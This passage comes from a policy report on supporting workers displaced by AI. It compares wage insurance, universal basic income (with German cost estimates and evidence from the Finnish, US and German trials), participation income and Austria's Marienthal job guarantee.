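Like sanctions, wage insurance could in theory push people into jobs that suit them poorly, which would keep their pay low after the payments end. The American results suggest that any such losses were smaller than the gains from returning to work sooner. Sweden's sanctions also got people into work faster, but at lower hourly pay. The two studies covered very different workers, so they do not prove that a payment works better than a penalty, but they are a good reason to try the payment first.

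*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and found that wage insurance and retraining might have similar long-run effects on displaced workers' employment and earnings. A claimant who takes a job with wage insurance earns a wage straight away instead of waiting until a course ends.

Other schemes were less successful. *What if the government insured you against a pay cut?*, a newspaper column, reports that studies of Canadian and German schemes found no large effect on how quickly people returned to work. The American evidence also comes from people around 50 who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. A 30-year-old programmer who loses her job has more years to rebuild her career, and may lose more by leaving it early.

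### What a national scheme might cost

The economist Robert Litan has argued for insuring displaced workers' earnings since the 1980s. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, he estimates the cost of a scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Whether any such scheme is affordable depends mainly on how many people qualify and how much each receives.

McKinsey estimates that 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, or 1.1 million a year. Paying each of them $10,000, the American trade scheme's cap for most of its existence, would cost roughly $11 billion for each year's group. Paying each as much as the translator received, about $20,700 at the exchange rate used earlier, would cost nearly $23 billion. Even if 1.1 million people a year did have to leave, both totals are probably too high, because some would move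 to jobs that pay as well as their old ones and others would retire.

The government would get some of the money back. For each month that the German translator starts work sooner, it saves €1,579 in benefit and collects roughly €680 from her in tax and contributions, about €2,260 in total. She would have to start about eight months sooner for the government to recover the €18,000. A scheme this generous is therefore unlikely to pay for itself, even though the capped American one did.

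### Objections to paying people to move

Wage insurance may pay people to do what they would have done anyway. If half of the recipients would have taken the same jobs just as soon without it, the other half would have to start work 16 months sooner for the example scheme to break even. This is a serious objection to generous payments, but it does not undermine the finding that the American programme paid for itself, because that comparison already included people who would have moved to new jobs anyway.

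Employers could also capture part of the payment by offering lower wages. If the care home cuts its offer by €100, the scheme pays €50 more, so the translator loses only €50 and has less reason to object. The employer has little to gain from paying everyone less if she is the only insured applicant, but much more if thousands of insured office workers apply for the same jobs. Collective agreements and the American rule on prevailing wages would limit such cuts, and a scheme could copy Switzerland by counting the new wage as at least the customary local wage when it calculates the worker's loss.

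A harder problem is that AI may eliminate the next job too. An official who approves a course in payroll or programming has to judge whether the work will last long enough to repay the cost. Courses that lead to several occupations, or to work that someone has to do in person, are probably safer. Wage insurance doesn't require officials to make this judgment, but a claimant who loses her new job as well could have a lower wage floor on her next claim. A law could prevent this by keeping her old reference earnings until the wage insurance ends.

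*AI Disruption Plan*, by the American think tank Third Way, proposes federal wage insurance because retraining alone may not replace the income of many people in mid-career or later. It makes sense to offer wage insurance to older workers, who have less time to recover the cost of a course and more past pay to insure. Graduates with no previous wage to insure would need training and a jobseeker's allowance instead.

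Solon and Gramm object to the whole approach in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, arguing that earlier programmes did little for workers changing jobs and raised costs for society, and that new ones could leave millions idle. The trial of training funds partly supports their argument, but the research on trade assistance does not. Their warning about idleness applies mainly to income paid during training, because wage insurance goes only to people who have taken a job.

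Whether these payments last could also depend on how a government limits and funds them. Transition Wages would be for people displaced by AI, so it could face the same problems of proof as Trade Adjustment Assistance. Wyden has proposed a tax on data centre operators to help fund support for workers. The Economic Policy Institute warns that a separate programme for AI could be at risk whenever Congress has to renew it, as the trade programme was.

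## Replacing the test with a universal basic income

Wage insurance and retraining leave the suitable-work test in place. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of their means or willingness to work, could remove it. The bookkeeper could then turn down the warehouse job without giving a caseworker a reason. Whether she would be better off depends on how much the UBI paid and whether she could still claim unemployment insurance.

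### Three proposals that people confuse

Someone who wants to abolish the duty to accept work may have any of these in mind:

- **A UBI in place of unemployment insurance.** Everyone receives the same amount and the insurance benefit ends, so there is nothing left to test.
- **A UBI beneath unemployment insurance.** Everyone receives the UBI, and people who lose their jobs can still claim insurance. The suitability test still applies to the insurance.
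- **Unemployment benefit with no duty to accept work.** This is not a UBI, because only insured people who lose their jobs receive it, but it removes the test while it lasts.

The table compares these proposals for two German workers who lose their jobs to AI, one who earned €4,000 a month before tax and one who earned €1,800. Both are single, childless and under 50, have long insurance records, and pay €500 a month for rent and heating. The UBI is €1,200 a month, tax-free. In proposals that combine the UBI with unemployment insurance, the UBI counts towards the insurance benefit, so the fund pays only the difference.

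Their insurance runs out after 12 months. By month 18 they depend on means-tested basic income support, which pays a single person €563 a month plus reasonable housing costs.

| Monthly income | Earned €4,000: month 2 | Earned €4,000: month 18 | Earned €1,800: month 2 | Earned €1,800: month 18 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Present rules | €1,579 | €1,063 | €820 | €1,063 |
| UBI in place of insurance | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
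| UBI beneath insurance | €1,579 | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Insurance with no duty to accept work | €1,579 | €1,063 | €820 | €1,063 |

Replacing the insurance with a universal basic income would cost the higher earner €379 a month at first, when she may still have a mortgage based on her old salary. The lower earner would gain up to €380, but her gain might be smaller if she has few savings, because existing basic income support can top up a low insurance benefit.

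In month 18, the UBI would leave both of them €137 a month better off. If their rent and heating came to more than €637, they would be worse off unless housing support continued. Someone whose partner earns too much for her to qualify for basic income support would gain the whole €1,200. The German employment agency pays the health insurance contributions of people on unemployment benefit, and a government that abolished the benefit would need another way to cover those contributions.

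### Refusing a job and finding one

The household job at €2,500 a month from the earlier example would have raised the German translator's income by only €205 in month 8, before expenses. If a UBI replaced her insurance, she could refuse the job without penalty, and she would keep the UBI if she took it. If the taxes to fund the UBI took another third of her gross wage, or €833, the job would still add €951 a month to her income (1,784 − 833), giving her a stronger financial reason to accept it than she had under insurance.

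If the insurance topped up a UBI, the office could withhold only the top-up. A three-week sanction would cost the higher earner about €265, compared with €1,105 now. The lower earner would have no top-up to lose, so the test would no longer affect her. The larger the UBI, the more the test would be limited to people who used to be well paid.

Insurance with no duty to accept work would give the higher earner the most freedom in her first year, because refusing the €2,500 job would cost her only the €205. Some people would probably claim for longer, because sanctions have made claimants start work sooner. When the insurance ended, she would again have to accept almost any job, unless the law removed that duty from basic income support too.

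A UBI could also make it harder to help people find work. *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income* (Browne and Immervoll, 2018) points out that governments now tie benefits to job search and employment services, and that these services are harder to target when everyone receives the payment. An employment office could still offer advice and training to anyone who asked, but it would have to find the people who needed help and did not ask.

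### What a UBI would cost in Germany

Germany has about 69.5 million adults and 14 million children. If each adult received €1,200 a month and each child €600, the gross cost would be:

- Adults: 69.5 million × €1,200 × 12 = about €1,001 billion a year
- Children: 14 million × €600 × 12 = about €101 billion a year
- Total: about €1.1 trillion a year

The basic income would cost about a quarter of Germany's annual GDP. Unemployment insurance benefits cost well under €50 billion a year, so abolishing them would pay for less than a twentieth of it.

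The gross cost exaggerates the burden, because most people would pay the tax as well as receive the UBI. The net cost is the money that moves from people who lose on balance to people who gain. German wages and profits total roughly €3.3 trillion a year. If the government replaced no benefits, it would need an extra tax of about a third on all this income. A single person earning €3,600 a month would pay €1,200 more in tax and receive €1,200 in UBI, so her income would not change. Someone earning €1,800 would gain €600, and someone earning €4,000 would lose €133.

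This calculation assumes that people would keep earning as much as before, which is doubtful with a tax that high. The government could lower the tax by ending child benefit and student grants, or by abolishing the tax-free allowance. It could also exclude the roughly 17 million people aged 67 or over from the UBI, which would save about €245 billion, or deduct the UBI from their pensions. Pensioners who had paid contributions for forty years would probably object to a deduction.

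In an extended version of a policy brief that the OECD published in 2017, Browne and Immervoll calculated how large a UBI four countries could have afforded, based on their 2015 tax and benefit rules. In their calculations, the UBI replaced most benefits for people below retirement age, including unemployment insurance. Governments taxed the UBI and abolished tax-free allowances. Disabled people kept any higher benefits, and tenants kept housing benefit. Browne and Immervoll set the UBI at the level that cost the government nothing extra.

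| Country | Affordable UBI per adult, monthly | Poverty line for a single person | Extra tax revenue, % of GDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finland | €527 | €1,074 | 10.2 |
| France | €456 | €909 | 5.6 |
| Italy | €158 | €737 | 2.0 |
| United Kingdom | £230 | £702 | 6.1 |

Even with large tax rises, these amounts were at most about half the poverty line. The British figure was 28 per cent below the existing minimum benefit, and raising it to that level would have required increasing every income tax rate by a quarter.

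Under a universal basic income, people on unemployment insurance, early retirees and lone parents would often have lost income. Many couples and middle-income households would have gained, because they received little under the existing rules. According to the OECD (2017), 7 per cent of people in British working-age households would have fallen into poverty and 2 per cent would have escaped it.

These results are a strong argument against replacing unemployment insurance with a UBI of this size. They are weaker evidence about a larger UBI, or about an economy in which AI has greatly increased profits that a government could tax. They also don't include the value of reaching people whom insurance misses, such as the accounting graduate and the freelance translator.

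### Finland's experiment without conditions

Finland came closest to testing what happens when unemployed people no longer have to look for work. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) describes how the government randomly chose 2,000 people from about 175,000 aged 25 to 58 who were receiving the minimum unemployment benefit in November 2016. For two years, the 2,000 received €560 a month whether or not they looked for work, and kept it if they found a job. Nobody could opt out, so the results do not depend on who volunteered.

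The payment was about the same as recipients' previous benefit after tax, so it made no difference to most people who stayed out of work, but those who took a job kept much more of their wage. On average, someone starting work at €2,000 a month had previously lost 65.5 per cent of the wage to taxes and reduced benefits, and with the payment they lost 42.5 per cent.

In the first year, the recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more. Earnings hardly changed either, so there is no sign that the freedom to refuse work led to better-paid jobs. Verho and colleagues calculate that employment would have risen by about 25 per cent if people had responded to the extra income from work as strongly as participants in an earlier Canadian trial of wage subsidies.

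In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group's average of 77. The advocacy network BIEN treats this as clear evidence that a UBI increases employment. VATT, the Finnish research institute that carried out the evaluation, is more cautious because the government changed the benefit rules in January 2018. People could then lose 4.65 per cent of their benefit for three months if, in the previous three months, they had neither worked for 18 hours nor spent five days in an employment programme. The change affected the control group more, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the UBI. VATT's caution is justified, although one might have expected a stricter rule for the control group to narrow the gap.

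Most recipients kept using the employment service, although the basic income did not require it. In the first year, about two-thirds agreed a job-search plan with a caseworker, and recipients spent only 11 per cent fewer days in employment programmes than the control group. But 42 per cent of recipients had been receiving supplements for children that took their old benefit above the €560 basic income. To claim the difference, they had to stay registered and follow the ordinary rules. Programmes also paid participants an extra amount averaging about 14 per cent of their benefit. A government that made job-search help voluntary might therefore keep many people in it by paying them a little to attend.

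The UBI seems to have improved mental health. In a survey, recipients reported more satisfaction with their lives and less mental strain, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, by Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, found from medical records that the UBI reduced the share of people buying psychiatric medicines by 1.6 percentage points, from 20 per cent. Most of the effects faded after the payments stopped.

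The experiment is a better guide to the assistance tier than to unemployment insurance. About 87 per cent of recipients had been on Finland's means-tested benefit, and about a third had only a basic education. The experiment excluded Finns on the earnings-related benefit, which averaged €1,371 a month and went to members of unemployment funds with a recent work record. The bookkeeper, with twelve years of contributions, is more like them than like the people in the trial.

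The Finnish evidence also does not show the effect of keeping unemployment insurance but dropping the duty to accept work. The Finnish recipients kept their money when they found a job, whereas insurance benefits normally stop. Without that incentive, removing the duty could have a worse effect on employment.

### Extra cash in the United States and Germany

The American research group OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. All participants were 21 to 40 when they enrolled. Unlike the Finnish payment, this money came on top of most participants' existing income.

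Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in work. Recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year, but the payments left them much better off overall. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs. This weakens the argument that people with a secure income will hold out for better work, although most recipients had not been displaced from a skilled occupation and may have had few better jobs to wait for.

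Germany's privately funded Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid just over 100 people €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. Recipients were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had middling incomes, and researchers compared them with about 1,580 similar people. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin) reported in 2025 that recipients kept working about 40 hours a week on average, changed jobs more often and were more satisfied with their lives. The group was too small to reveal a modest fall in hours of the kind found in the United States.

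None of these trials tests a UBI when jobs are scarce. In Finland, the share of the control group with some work rose from 8 to 18 per cent during the first year, so employers were hiring. There were also too few recipients to change wages or the number of applicants for each vacancy, and the government did not raise income tax to pay for the trials. Recipients knew the money would stop after two or three years, so giving up a career was risky.

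A shortage of jobs could change the results in either direction. If a recipient worked less, someone else might work those hours, so the economy would lose less output. But greater rewards for work would have little effect if nobody was hiring, and the right to refuse an offer would matter less to someone who received no offers. If the UBI were permanent, more people might leave work altogether.

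### A UBI for lasting job loss

The strongest case for a UBI assumes that AI will permanently reduce the need for human work. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this argument in a 2026 essay. He thinks a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support if AI displaces many people and "permanently drives down the demand for labor". A UBI could provide that support, funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Amodei also called for wage insurance and for tax incentives to discourage layoffs. His position is therefore compatible with keeping unemployment insurance until the loss of work proves lasting.

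Technology leaders disagree about what form the payment should take. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" and says work will become optional within 10 to 20 years. Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough by themselves. He now favours giving people a stake in the wealth AI produces, for example through a public fund. A stake could grow with AI profits, but it could shrink in a bad year, when displaced workers might need the money most.

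Another argument for a basic income is that it would support consumer demand. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the writer Martin Ford, who argues that if jobs no longer give people money to spend, something else must, or businesses will lose their customers. This is a reason to give money to people without wages, but not proof that everyone must receive it. Extended unemployment benefits would also support spending, as long as enough displaced people could claim them.

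Some supporters want a UBI even if most people keep their jobs. In *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (2026), Mureithi argues that the public should share in the wealth that AI creates, and that economic security should not depend entirely on employment. This argument depends little on the Finnish employment results and mainly on whether a UBI would share the gains better than lower taxes, public services or larger benefits for people with low incomes.

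*Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reports that the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants to keep considering a basic income as a response to job losses from AI. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose party opposes the idea, said in November that he saw many drawbacks, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that such questions needed thought, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026).

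### The case for keeping insurance

As long as most people can still find work, insurance directs much more of the money to those who have lost their income. Andrea Nahles, the head of the German employment agency, estimates that AI could eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years while a similar number of new ones appear. That is about 53,000 lost jobs a year. Paying each of those workers the translator's benefit for a full year would cost about €1 billion, while the UBI would have a gross cost of €1.1 trillion. This comparison overstates insurance's advantage, because a UBI would also help people whom employers never hired, and the government would recover much of the gross cost in tax. But if Nahles is right, the gap is too large for these corrections to change the conclusion.

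Browne and Immervoll also note that spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically when people lose their jobs in a slump, which supports demand, while spending on a UBI stays the same. But a UBI has an advantage in a long crisis because it does not run out after 12 or 26 weeks.

If AI permanently reduces employment, unemployment insurance and a UBI will both need money from sources other than wages. Unemployment insurance would lose contributions just as claims rose, and a UBI funded by income tax would also lose revenue. A tax on AI is one possible source, but the experts interviewed by Kipper (2026), in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, warned that it would threaten medium-sized firms and make Germany less competitive. These objections apply less to Amodei's suggestion of a higher tax on capital gains, which would not charge a firm for using AI. Investors might still move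 their money abroad unless other countries also raised the tax.

Equitable Growth takes a position between the two camps and argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies in addition to unemployment insurance. Under this approach, a government could improve insurance now and add a broader payment later. Deciding when to add it would be difficult, because a government that waits for proof that job losses are permanent may leave many people without income for years.

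### Participation income and guaranteed jobs

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise in his 1996 article *The Case for a Participation Income*. Everyone who contributed to society would receive a flat payment. People could contribute through paid work, study, caring for a relative or recognised voluntary work. Those who were too ill to work, or who were unemployed and available for a job, would also qualify.

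A participation income would let the bookkeeper refuse the warehouse job if she was taking an auditing course or caring for her father. If she qualified only because she was available for work, the office would still have to decide which jobs she could turn down. She could avoid that question by volunteering, but someone would then have to check that she did. A participation income would therefore replace some disputes about suitable work with disputes about what counts as a contribution. Voters may accept it more readily than a UBI, and it would suit a world with too few jobs, where many useful activities might be unpaid.

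The OECD's slides on *Basic Income as a policy option* (2017) list other partial versions, including a UBI that people could draw for only a limited number of years over their lifetime and one that began with new cohorts of young adults. Starting with young adults would reach many newcomers who have no insurance. But a 45-year-old translator would receive nothing, so it could not replace her unemployment benefit.

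A job guarantee takes the opposite approach to a UBI by offering work to everyone who wants it. Austria tried this in Gramatneusiedl, a small town that includes Marienthal, where researchers in the 1930s documented how unemployment damaged a whole community. From October 2020, AMS offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. People first took a preparatory course, then moved into either a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or a job that the project created. Both kinds of job paid at least the collectively agreed wage. Residents could decline without losing their benefit.

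Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the pilot in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2023). They randomly assigned 62 people to start immediately or a few months later, and also compared the town with similar ones. The guarantee raised employment and income, gave people's days more structure and improved their social contacts, but had no clear effect on physical health. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply. The trial was very small and most participants had been unemployed for a long time, so it is weak evidence about thousands of newly displaced office workers.

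A job guarantee creates vacancies, an advantage it has over every suitable-work rule. In the earlier example of mass displacement, 7,300 of the 10,000 bookkeepers were without work after six months, even under the loose rule. Paying each of them the warehouse wage of 1,600 a month instead of a benefit of 1,200 would cost an extra 2.9 million a month, plus supervision and materials. The government would also have to find useful work for all of them, and that work might use little of what they know.

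How a guaranteed job affects the right to refuse work depends on whether the job is compulsory. A voluntary offer, like the one in Marienthal, gives the bookkeeper another choice and leaves her protection unchanged. If the law counted the guaranteed job as suitable work, the office would always have a job to offer her, so a shortage of vacancies would no longer protect her from sanctions. In Austria she could still refuse a guaranteed job outside her occupation if it paid less than her wage floor, but only until her insurance benefit ran out.
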